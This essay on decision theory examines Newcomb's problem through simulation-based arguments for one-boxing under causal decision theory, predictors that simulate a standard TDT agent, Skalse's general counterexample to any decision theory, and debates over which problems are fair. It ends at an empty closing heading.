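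A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the Predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that people can base the choice on any part of themselves. He later narrowed the claim, saying that the Predictor must reproduce the person at the moment of choice, along with anything the choice might depend on. The same reader then pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor could just check whether people knew and accepted it.

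A Predictor may need simulations to predict people who waver, but not to predict someone who has defended one-boxing in print for thirty years. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum essay that argues for one-boxing on causal grounds, claims that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. This is too strong for people with settled views, and also for simple programs, since a Predictor can sometimes prove what a program will output without running it.

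### How a CDT agent comes to take one box

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of the participant is conscious and has thoughts like hers. Aaronson notes that she can't prove she is real by pinching herself, because the copy pinches itself too. She therefore doesn't know whether the Predictor has already filled the box or is waiting to see what she does.

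Neal first wrote up this idea in the 1980s, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and published it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He finds it strange that Lewis and others described prediction by replica without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real participant or the copy, and wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the real participant receives.

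| | Agent is real, copy one-boxes | Agent is real, copy two-boxes | Agent is the copy, real participant one-boxes | Agent is the copy, real participant two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer better in every column. If the agent is the copy, its choice comes before the Predictor fills the box and causes the Predictor to fill it or leave it empty. The expected causal gain from one-boxing is

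0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent therefore takes one box, and the figure doesn't depend on R. Nozick's friend, who was supposed to hope that you take both boxes, no longer supports the case for doing so. The friend may exist only outside the simulation. Neal argues that a friend who is in the room and understands the situation will recommend one box.

EDT also recommends taking one box, and values it R × $999,000 above taking two. When R is close to 1, that is about twice the causal figure, because EDT also counts the evidence that the other participant has probably one-boxed, while CDT counts only what this participant causes. If both one-box, their two gains of $499,500 add up to $999,000, the difference between leaving with $1,000,000 and leaving with $1,000.

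An FDT agent doesn't need to think it might be the copy in order to one-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that theories like FDT have the agent influence both its own physical choice and the forecast at once, whereas in the simulation argument it influences only one of these.

### What the calculation assumes

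The copy has to care what the real participant receives. If it cares only about its own fate, its choice makes no difference to it, because the simulation ends either way. The agent will then decide as if it were real, and under CDT it takes both boxes. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, since the copy has the participant's thoughts and is never sure that it isn't her. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute and the same attitude would leave them unconcerned about their future selves. In his 2006 paper, he adds that the participant might have meant to give the money to charity anyway. Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings, and in his later *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) he describes the copy and the real person as "tethered together" by common interests.

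The copy needs to care only a little about the real participant for the argument to work. If it values a dollar for the real participant at c times a dollar of its own, and the agent has even odds of being the copy, one-boxing is better whenever c is above 0.001. The argument works for a program that wants more paperclips in the real world. It fails only for an agent whose goals are almost entirely about itself, such as a program that wants pleasant experiences for itself.

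The agent must also assign some probability to being the copy, though it needn't be one half. If that probability is s, one-boxing gains an average of s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000 over two-boxing, which is positive when s is above 1 in 1,001. The conclusion therefore holds even if the agent seriously doubts the premises. If an agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the Predictor runs a conscious simulation, and divides that chance equally between being the copy and being real, one-boxing is still better by $4,005.

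Neal sets aside agents that merely suspect they are being simulated, but they are a problem for his wider position. He thinks CDT rightly recommends both boxes when the Predictor only sorts people into categories. But a CDT agent with a slight suspicion that it is being simulated will take one box, even if the Predictor looked only at its age and schooling.

Someone who rejects functionalism may think that a simulation of her would be a "zombie", with no experiences, and be sure that she isn't one. Neal says she should treat the forecast like one based on categories, which for him means taking both boxes. But an accurate zombie reasons the same way and also concludes that it is not a zombie. It takes both boxes, so the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000.

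One could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to know that the Predictor filled the box before they chose. Neal accepts this as a reasonable reading of the rules, but says that nobody could then stage the problem with a nearly perfect Predictor. If the rules don't require that knowledge, he says, CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. Either way, he argues, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing when R is close to 1 is no evidence for EDT over CDT. This weakens a popular argument for EDT, provided that no method other than simulation could be as accurate.

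### Three simulations and a majority vote

A Predictor that cannot simulate people perfectly might run several simulations, with random variation between them, and predict the majority choice. Neal analyzes a case with three simulations in which the variation comes from participants who deliberately choose at random. The real participant and each simulated copy independently take one box with probability p.

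At least two of the three copies take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

so the real participant's expected payoff is

u = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest where its rate of change with p is zero, which requires 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000. This gives p = 0.999833306, so the participant should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The Predictor then fills the box with probability 0.999999917, its accuracy is 0.999833222, and the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08.

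Random choice gains eight cents here because if one copy takes both boxes, the other two outvote it. A single simulation has no other copies to outvote it. Aaronson calculates that the expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when the participant always takes one box.

Neal also checks that the participants themselves would want to randomise. Each has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being one of the copies. A copy's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from one-boxing is therefore

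−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This is zero at the same value of p. Two-boxing would look better if p were slightly higher, and one-boxing would if it were slightly lower, so an agent that adjusts its policy will return to this point. Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must always make the same choice.

Eight cents is negligible, but the same formula has a more serious consequence, which Neal does not draw. Suppose the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, and so expects its copies to do the same. If it is a copy, the other two will outvote it whatever it does. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing therefore has an expected cost of $250 and no expected benefit, so the agent takes both boxes and the real participant receives $1,000.

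Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent is sure of choosing it. In this problem, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, and so is taking one box with probability 0.999833306. Always taking one box is not, because the agent would then expect to gain $250 by taking both. Ratifiability alone therefore gives a CDT agent no reason to prefer the mixed policy, which is worth a million dollars, to always taking both boxes, which is worth a thousand.

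### When beliefs about being a copy repair CDT

Cooper and colleagues ask when a CDT agent can reach the *ex ante* optimal policy through reasonable beliefs about where in the problem it is. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff, judged before the problem begins, given that the agent follows it.

Even in simple cases, it is not obvious what probability an agent should assign to being the simulated copy. Cooper and colleagues model a Predictor with an accuracy of 0.75 as one that tosses a fair coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent once and follows the copy's choice. One view, called halfing, keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it evenly between the real agent and the copy, so the probability of being the copy is 1/4. Another, called thirding, weights each possibility by the expected number of instances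 of the agent. That number is 1/2 for each of the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the copy, so each gets a probability of 1/3.

With the usual prizes, a CDT agent takes one box on either view. But suppose the visible prize is $400,000. One-boxing then yields $750,000 on average, and two-boxing yields $650,000. By thirding, the expected causal gain from one-boxing is (1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $400,000, or about $66,667. By halfing, it is (1/4) × $1,000,000 − (3/4) × $400,000, or −$50,000, so only the thirder takes one box.

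In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that when everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, the *ex ante* optimal policy is always ratifiable for a CDT agent that uses a generalised form of thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to Predictors and other agents that respond to the policy in more complicated ways. They write π for the agent's policy and F(π) for the policy that another part of the world follows as a result.

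If F amounts to sampling the agent's choices a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results, as the majority vote does, the agent can treat each sample as a simulation that it might itself be. Piccione and Rubinstein's result then applies directly. This works when F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. If F is only differentiable, so that it responds approximately linearly to small changes in the policy, a weaker version works, in which the agent uses a simulation model that is accurate only near the policy it expects to follow.

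Cooper and colleagues also prove that differentiability is enough without any simulation model. The more strongly a part of the world responds to the agent's policy, the more weight the agent gives to being that part. They suggest that if something will act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should regard it as a copy, however it works inside. This is harder to accept than the original argument, because a person may reasonably wonder whether she is a conscious simulation, but it is much less clear what it would mean to wonder whether she is somebody else's calculation.

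Under each of these approaches, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that satisfy

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a.

This means that a small shift towards any single action does not raise the agent's expected payoff to first order. The best policy always passes this test, but so can others, such as always taking both boxes in the majority vote. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, even the worst possible policy passes. Their theorems therefore show that the best policy is consistent with CDT, but not that a CDT agent will follow it.

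If the Predictor's response to the policy is not continuous, CDT may be unable to endorse the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which the Predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it forecasts any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink. Suppose the agent is sure it will follow this policy. If it is a simulation in the Predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking would be better. Drinking therefore looks better overall, so the policy of never drinking is not ratifiable.

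No change in the agent's beliefs can fix this as long as those beliefs meet two modest conditions. The agent must take seriously that it might be any exact copy of itself that might exist, and it must give no probability to situations that cannot arise. The repair can also fail if the agent and its copies cannot randomise independently, as Cooper and colleagues show with a seller who predicts which box a buyer will choose.

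### A sign that only the real agent can see

All of this requires that the agent cannot tell whether it is the copy. Suppose instead that the real room has a red lamp, the simulated room does not, and the agent knows this. The copy sees no lamp, realises it is the copy, and takes one box for the real agent's sake, so the Predictor fills the opaque box. The real agent sees the lamp, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,001,000.

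A CDT agent behaves this way without planning ahead. So does an EDT agent, because once it sees the lamp, it knows what a copy without the lamp would have done. An FDT agent treats the two rooms as different inputs to its decision procedure, and the best policy is to take one box without the lamp and both boxes with it. The Predictor is wrong every time, even if it copied the agent's mind perfectly.

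A weak sign that the agent is in the real room does not justify taking both boxes. If the agent starts with even odds and sees something ten times as likely in the real room as in the simulation, it still has a 1 in 11 chance of being the simulated copy, and one-boxing is better by $90,000 on average. By causal reasoning, it should take both boxes only if the sign is more than a thousand times as likely in the real room.

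The Predictor's announcement can be such a sign. If the Predictor tells only the real participant that it has simulated her, she knows something that her copy doesn't. To prevent this, the Predictor must tell the copy the same thing, including that the box has already been filled, which is false in the copy's case. A participant who knew that the Predictor never lied, even to copies, could conclude from the announcement that she was real.

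An agent could also arrange a sign before the examination, for example by asking a friend to send a dated message into the room with a digital signature that the Predictor can't forge. The Predictor can read the plan in the agent's memory but can't produce the message in advance, so to stay accurate it must keep the message out of the real room as well. Neal therefore requires both rooms to be isolated from the outside world.

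A visible difference can also hurt agents that reason alike. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. Each twin can see which one she is, so neither can believe that she might be the other, although their choices are still linked. The argument from uncertainty therefore doesn't apply, and twins who follow CDT both defect, even though both would do better if they cooperated. The red lamp helps the real participant only because the copy is willing to one-box on its own.

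A reliable simulation must therefore reproduce everything that could affect the choice or tell the agent where it is, including the furniture, the time on the clock, and any prompt that would lead the agent to rewrite itself. If the copy receives the same prompts, it will make the same changes to itself, and the Predictor will see the result. The simulation doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the world. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that some artificial agents perceive their surroundings only as a stream of bits, which a simulator can in principle make identical to the real one. Developers routinely test such agents in ways the agents can't distinguish from actual use, so the agents would be justified in being unsure whether they are being tested.

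In his 2006 paper, Neal imagines a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes puts the wrong amount in the box. The assistant's mistakes are unrelated to how any participant thinks, so no participant has reason to believe that she in particular can beat the game. But if the simulation goes wrong whenever a participant thinks of a certain argument, a participant who thinks of it has reason to doubt the forecast about her.

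## A predictor that simulates a standard agent instead of the one choosing

A predictor that simulates its participants has to build a new simulation for each one. It could save work by simulating one standard program and using the result for everyone. Its forecast would then be right about agents that decide as the standard program does, but agents that decide differently could profit from its mistakes.

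*Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone posted on LessWrong in 2012, describes two problems of this kind. In both, the standard program follows TDT, the forerunner of FDT, and TDT agents end up with less than CDT and EDT agents. This is awkward for TDT's supporters, who recommend the theory because they expect its followers to do better when somebody can predict them.

### Two boxes and a simulated TDT agent

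The first problem uses the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. The Predictor, which always tells the truth, announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. It doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose.

A TDT agent treats its decision as the output of the same computation that ran in the simulation. If that computation outputs taking both boxes, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000, whereas if it outputs taking only the opaque box, the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes only the opaque box, as it does in the standard problem.

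A CDT agent takes both boxes, as always. An EDT agent takes one box in the standard problem, but here it also takes both, because it can work out that the simulated TDT agent took one box, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. Both agents leave with $1,001,000.

The difference can be much larger than $1,000 because, as drnickbone points out, the transparent box could hold almost as much as the opaque one. If it holds $999,000, everyone else leaves with $1,999,000, while a TDT agent still takes only the opaque box because one-boxing brings it $1,000,000 and two-boxing would bring it $999,000.

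A Predictor could do the same to FDT or UDT agents by simulating one of them. If it simulates a CDT agent, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. CDT agents then do as well as anyone, but this hardly supports CDT, because every participant would have been richer if the Predictor had simulated a TDT agent.

### Ten boxes and one prize

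In the second problem, the agent may take only one of ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000. The Predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that this agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one.

Suppose a TDT agent takes box i with probability pᵢ. The money is in the box with the smallest of these probabilities, so the agent wins with probability

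min(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀).

Ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be greater than 1/10. The TDT agent therefore does best by choosing each box with probability 1/10, which gives it a 10 percent chance of winning. All ten boxes then tie, and the money goes in box 1. Any agent that doesn't follow TDT can work this out, take box 1, and win every time. With n boxes, the TDT agent's chance is 1/n, and the others can still always win.

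For comparison, a reader of the post offered a simpler game in which the Predictor simulates the participant itself and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated participant leaves behind. A participant that always makes the same choice gets nothing, but one that chooses at random wins half the time. Another reader compared this to choosing the combination for a safe that a thief will try to open, where the owner's best defence is also to be unpredictable.

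Choosing at random works less well with the ten boxes because of the rule for ties. When the TDT agent makes all the boxes equally likely, the Predictor follows that rule and puts the money in a box that every other agent can identify. If the Predictor broke ties with a secret lottery, TDT agents would be at no disadvantage, because every agent would have a 10 percent chance of finding the money.

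### Whether a slightly altered agent can take both boxes

Another reader imagined TDT-prime, an agent that differs from TDT only in some detail that ought to be irrelevant, and thought it would take both boxes in the first problem and get $1,001,000. Someone else replied that if TDT-prime took both, the simulated TDT agent would too, since the two reason alike, and TDT-prime would get only $1,000. They disagreed about whether TDT-prime can treat itself as outside the reference class that the simulated agent represents.

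The most detailed answer in the comments uses two TDT programs called Alice and Bob. They are identical except for a code comment that gives the program's name and has no effect when the program runs. The Predictor simulates Alice and shows every participant the code it used. When Alice is the participant, she sees that the code matches her own exactly, so she has to take one box. Bob sees that the code differs from his. He knows that the simulated Alice was looking at her own code and must have taken one box, so he takes both.

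One critic found this inconsistent. Alice and Bob are supposed to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against each other because they recognise that they run the same algorithm. The critic asked how Bob could treat Alice's code as equivalent to his own in that game but different when choosing boxes.

Bob has to compare his situation with Alice's, as well as their code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each sees an opponent whose code matches their own except for the name, so the same algorithm gets equivalent inputs and gives the same output. In front of the boxes, the simulated Alice saw code that exactly matched hers, while Bob sees code that nearly matches his. The same algorithm can respond differently to these two inputs, just as it could if the real room had a lamp that the simulated room lacked.

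This seems right, but it helps Bob only if his algorithm takes the difference into account. If it discards comments before comparing programs, Bob's situation looks the same to him as Alice's does to her, and he takes one box. TDT-prime therefore takes both boxes only if its designers made it sensitive to a detail they would normally want it to ignore.

The Predictor can also say only that it simulated some TDT agent, so that Bob cannot tell whether it was him. Suppose that the simulated agent one-boxes whatever Bob does, unless their choices must agree. Bob should then take both boxes only if the probability that their choices must agree is below the usual threshold of 0.001.

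The follow-up post *Sneaky strategies for TDT*, also from 2012, turns Bob's reasoning into a general rule that an agent should take both boxes if it can prove it is not the simulated agent, and otherwise take one. Under this rule, only the exact program that the Predictor simulated does worse than other agents. But drnickbone worries that TDT programs with slightly different code might stop cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas, and thinks finding out would require a formal analysis. The comparison of situations suggests how they could keep cooperating, though nobody in the discussion writes out an algorithm for this.

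The rule also fails if the Predictor picks a TDT program at random and keeps its choice secret. No TDT agent can then prove that it wasn't picked, so all of them take one box, and CDT agents again leave with $1,000 more.

### Why becoming a CDT agent may not help

A TDT agent that knows it will face the first problem may seem to have a reason to turn itself into a CDT agent. drnickbone finds this paradoxical because TDT is supposed to make such changes unnecessary. Whether the change benefits the agent depends on what the simulated agent can do.

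Suppose the simulation includes the same opportunity to change. If the real agent becomes a CDT agent, so does the simulated one, which then takes both boxes. The Predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the real agent gets $1,000. A TDT agent can foresee this, so it stays as it is and gets $1,000,000.

Now suppose the simulation begins in front of the boxes, while the real agent gets its opportunity to change itself an hour earlier. The simulated agent never had that opportunity, so it takes one box whatever the real agent does. The change is now worth $1,000. But a TDT agent that understands the arrangement doesn't need it, because it remembers that hour and so knows it isn't the simulated agent. It can remain a TDT agent and take both boxes, as Bob did.

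A more thorough remedy would change how an agent identifies itself. A UDT agent normally looks for its own source code in the world and assumes that its decision takes effect wherever that code runs. It can do this through quining, a technique that lets a program contain a complete description of itself. When the Predictor simulates a standard UDT agent, this search finds the simulation, even though the programmer who built the real agent had no influence over the simulation.

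The agent could instead ask which program its programmer should have written. The Predictor would have simulated the standard UDT agent whatever the programmer wrote, so the programmer should have written a program that takes both boxes. An agent that reasons this way gets $1,001,000.

If the Predictor simulates an agent of this new kind, that agent also takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and no participant can get more than $1,000. The new agent never does worse than anyone else, but it gets $999,000 less when the Predictor simulates its kind than a TDT agent gets when the Predictor simulates a TDT agent. The new agent also gives up some cooperation, since two copies of the same code might not cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they came into existence independently. They would cooperate if their programmers' decisions were linked.

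### Splitting TDT agents with a random bit

In the ten-box problem, TDT agents can improve their chances by making themselves less alike. One proposal adds a random bit to each agent's code that determines whether the agent always takes box 1 or always takes box 2. *Sneaky strategies for TDT* proposes getting the same effect with a "favourite number" calculated from the agent's code.

If the Predictor simulates an agent that always takes box 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability and the money goes in box 2. If it simulates an agent that always takes box 2, the money goes in box 1. A TDT agent therefore wins whenever its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which is half the time. A CDT agent that doesn't know which kind of agent the Predictor simulated also wins half the time, so the TDT agent no longer does worse.

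The Predictor can restore the difference in several ways. It can reveal the simulated agent's code to everyone, including the simulated agent. A participant with exactly that code then has to choose evenly among the ten boxes, while all others take box 1 and win. The Predictor can also pool the choices of many TDT agents. If they relied on favourite numbers, none of them would take boxes 3 to 10, so the money would go in box 3 and they would all lose. They do better by choosing evenly, which again gives them a 10 percent chance of winning.

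TDT agents do much better in a further variant. The Predictor picks one TDT program at random, calculates from its code how likely it is to take each box, and shows the code to the participant. The simulated agent, however, sees the code of another randomly picked program. drnickbone suggests giving each TDT agent an "unlucky number" from 1 to 10, calculated from its code, and making it always least likely to take the box with that number. The money is then in the simulated agent's unlucky box, and the participant can work out which box that is from the code.

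Nine times in ten, the participant's own unlucky number differs from the simulated agent's, and the participant can take the winning box almost every time. Otherwise it has to choose nearly evenly among the ten boxes. Its chance of winning is therefore about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Other agents can win every time by reading the code, but a small change in what the simulated agent sees has cut TDT's disadvantage from 90 percentage points to 9.

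### Simulating a TDT agent or a CDT agent

The first problem may look like discrimination because it mentions TDT by name. In another version, the Predictor treats TDT and CDT exactly alike. It tosses a fair coin to decide which kind of agent to simulate, then fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box.

The CDT agent takes both boxes, whether it is simulated or real. The TDT agent takes one. The opaque box is full half the time, so TDT agents receive $500,000 on average and CDT agents receive $501,000. (Readers' comments give $500,500 for one or the other, which is a slip.)

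A TDT agent could not do better by taking both boxes, because its simulated counterpart would do the same. The opaque box would then always be empty, and everyone would get $1,000. More generally, if the Predictor simulates a TDT agent with probability t and otherwise simulates an agent that takes both boxes, a TDT agent should take one box whenever t is above 0.001. CDT agents still get $1,000 more than TDT agents.

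One reader concluded that CDT agents profit from the prudence of TDT agents, which suffer because CDT agents are not prudent. Another thought that CDT agents were making a mistake but losing less by it than one would expect. The table gives the average payoff to agents of one theory, depending on what agents of both theories do.

| | Agents of the other theory take one box | Agents of the other theory take both |
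|---|---|---|
| Agents of this theory take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Agents of this theory take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Agents of a given theory are $499,000 better off if they all take one box, whatever agents of other theories do. CDT agents get $1,000 more than TDT agents, but much less than they would if CDT recommended one-boxing. A causal theorist will answer that no single CDT agent can change what the simulated one did, but this assumes the agent is sure it isn't the simulated one.

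*Sneaky strategies for TDT* also considers a TDT agent that refuses to let any other kind of agent outperform it, perhaps in the hope that this will help TDT agents spread faster. In the first problem, it takes both boxes so that it and CDT agents each get $1,000. It gives up $999,000 to deny its rivals a $1,000 lead. One reader observed that this is sensible if the agent values beating its rivals that highly, but otherwise it should take the million.

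### Skalse's general schema

The problems so far defeat a particular theory, or the most common one. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for constructing such a problem for any theory. Suppose followers of a theory, XDT, do at least as well as any other agent in every fair problem. The following problem, DP(XDT), is meant to show that no such theory can exist.

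The agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and it may take either one but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it; otherwise it holds $2,000. The agent knows all of this.

The argument assumes that DP(XDT) is fair and that a satisfactory theory permits at least one option in every problem. The second assumption rules out theories that permit only ratifiable options, because some problems have no ratifiable option. XDT must then permit only the transparent box, only the opaque box, or either.

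| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | Followers of XDT get | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, followers of a theory YDT that gives the opposite advice get $1,000 more. In the third, YDT recommends the transparent box, which followers of XDT may also take but aren't guaranteed to. (Skalse describes the opaque box as full when discussing this exception, contrary to the rules of the problem.) So XDT can't guarantee that its followers do at least as well as everyone else.

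Adding an exception to XDT doesn't help. A modified theory, XDT+, could agree with XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it gives the best advice, but it would then fail in DP(XDT+). If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the recipe can specify those beliefs too.

CDT has trouble meeting the premise that a theory must permit at least one choice. If CDT permitted only the transparent box, a CDT agent that knew this would know that the opaque box was full, and CDT would tell it to take that one. If CDT permitted the opaque box, the agent would know that box was empty and should take the transparent one. CDT therefore has no consistent advice for an agent that knows what CDT advises. An FDT agent avoids this problem by considering what the opaque box would contain if its own decision procedure gave a different output. It takes the transparent box and leaves with $1,000,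 the most that any theory giving definite advice can earn its followers in the problem built around that theory.

Skalse explains why the problem is hard to dismiss. The participant can win, since a better option is available. The contents of the boxes depend only on what XDT permits, so nobody has to find out which theory the participant follows or predict what it will do. Every participant also finds the same boxes with the same contents, so James Joyce's defence of CDT, that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem had better options than two-boxers, does not apply.

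One could respond that followers of XDT and YDT do not face the same problem. Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box. Its follower will then think that taking the opaque box would be a sign that the box was empty, while a follower of YDT thinks the opaque box is full whichever box it takes. Skalse calls two situations physically equivalent if the options and their consequences are the same, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probabilities to everything. The two followers' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent.

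If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the argument fails, but so do many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent that know their own theories can predict their own choices, so they have different beliefs about the opaque box before choosing. Supporters of EDT and FDT would find this requirement hard to accept, since they often defend their theories by pointing out how much richer one-boxers are.

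Another response is that XDT can be right even though its followers get less. Buying a lottery ticket is normally a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. The comparison is imperfect, because the rules of DP(XDT), not luck, determine what is in the box. Still, XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box.

But a follower of YDT who takes the opaque box doesn't seem to be making a mistake either, so the rational choice would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this means the two agents face different problems. FDT's supporters can accept this dependence more easily than most, because FDT already tells an agent to choose the output of its own decision procedure that has the best results.

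### Which problems are fair

The remaining response is that these problems are unfair. For comparison, drnickbone gives a deliberately unfair problem, Discrimination, in which the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the participant is a TDT agent and fills it otherwise. The table shows average payoffs, assuming a perfect Predictor in Newcomb's problem.

| | Newcomb's problem | Discrimination | Simulated TDT agent | Coin toss between TDT and CDT |
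|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| EDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

Yudkowsky's standard of fairness requires that the same decision earn the same payoff. He applies it to the mechanism, the series of steps that determines the payoff. No step may refer to anything about the agent except what it chooses, or will choose, in a decision it actually faces. Newcomb's problem, as usually described, meets this standard.

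An outcome can depend on more than a person's choice even if everyone who made the same choice has had the same outcome. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who took A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month. But everyone who took B happened to have the same genotype, and people with a different genotype would have been ill for only a day if they had taken it.

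Discrimination fails this test because the Predictor reacts to the agent's theory. Strictly speaking, Newcomb's problem as Nozick first presented it also fails, because his Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin, even if the toss would have led them to take one box.

The problem in which the Predictor simulates a TDT agent passes the test. The Predictor runs a fixed program and never examines the participant. Anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. Even a TDT agent that took both boxes because of a hardware fault would get $1,001,000.

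Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* therefore said that the test meets Yudkowsky's definition of fairness but works like an unfair one. One explained that every other agent knows it is not in the simulation, but the TDT agent can't know this because of the kind of agent it is, regardless of what it decides. Another agreed and said that Yudkowsky's definition misses this kind of unfairness.

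Forbidding the Predictor to consult any program that might match the participant's would tighten the definition, but it would exclude many problems. These include an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two agents that follow the same theory, and the version in which the Predictor draws its simulated agent from a mixed population without mentioning any theory. The latter seems fair, because the Predictor is only expecting a stranger to behave like the agents it has met.

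The same problems cast doubt on Yudkowsky's use of an agent he calls Gloria as a standard for TDT. Gloria knows what each decision leads to in any fair problem and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. Yudkowsky says that no agent can systematically outperform her, and he intends TDT agents who know all the facts to decide as she does. When the predictor simulates a TDT agent, Gloria would take both boxes, because two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The TDT agent takes only one, so it doesn't match her. If it took both, the opaque box would be empty and both agents would get $1,000.

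Gloria cannot exist as described in the version of Skalse's problem that uses her own procedure. If she takes the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000, and she should have taken that one instead. If she takes the opaque box, it is empty. Her definition requires her to know something that no agent could know about a problem that contains its own procedure.

### The two-boxer's reply

TDT's supporters are tempted to say that a Predictor that simulates a TDT agent merely rewards people for following a worse theory. Two-boxers have long made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky's version of the exchange, someone asks a causal theorist why followers of another theory, Q, do so much better, and the theorist answers that one could just as easily imagine a Predictor that punishes followers of Q.

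Yudkowsky accepts that one can imagine this, but says the cases differ. A Predictor that hates followers of Q leaves their box empty whatever they will decide. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box for any reason gets the million, even if it chose by alphabetical order.

This separates Newcomb's problem from Discrimination, but not from the problem with the simulated TDT agent, where anyone who takes both boxes gets the full amount, whatever their reason. TDT's supporters need a different contrast. If all CDT agents took one box in Newcomb's problem, each would gain $999,000, whereas if all TDT agents took both boxes when the Predictor simulates a TDT agent, each would lose $999,000. So only CDT agents have a better policy available. But this counts against CDT only for someone who already thinks an agent should consider what would happen if everyone with its decision procedure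 chose differently.

A causal theorist can also define fairness more narrowly, so that the payoffs in a fair problem may depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky calls such problems action-determined and claims that no agent can outperform a CDT agent in them, so CDT would seem to be the best theory by this standard. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because the Predictor acts on a choice that is still to come.

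Skalse's schema also refutes that claim. In DP(CDT), the boxes' contents depend on what CDT permits, and the only thing about the participant that affects the payoff is which box they take. The problem is therefore action-determined, so CDT can't be defended here with the objection that Newcomb's problem is unfair. Whatever a CDT agent does, some other agent is sure to do at least as well and may do better.

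Yudkowsky cares about predicted choices because people really do predict one another. He uses Parfit's example of a traveller stranded in the desert who promises to reward a driver for a lift home. The driver can read faces and knows whether the traveller will keep the promise. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. A driver who leaves behind people who won't pay is avoiding a loss, not trying to reward irrationality.

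A small change to this story gives an everyday version of the simulated TDT agent. Suppose the driver cannot read faces, but knows that most travellers on this road keep their promises. The driver then picks up everyone. Honest travellers get home and pay $100, and a dishonest one gets home and pays nothing. The dishonest traveller does better only because the driver's forecast is based on how other travellers behave. If most travellers reasoned the same way as the dishonest one, the driver would stop for nobody.

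### Whether any theory could be best

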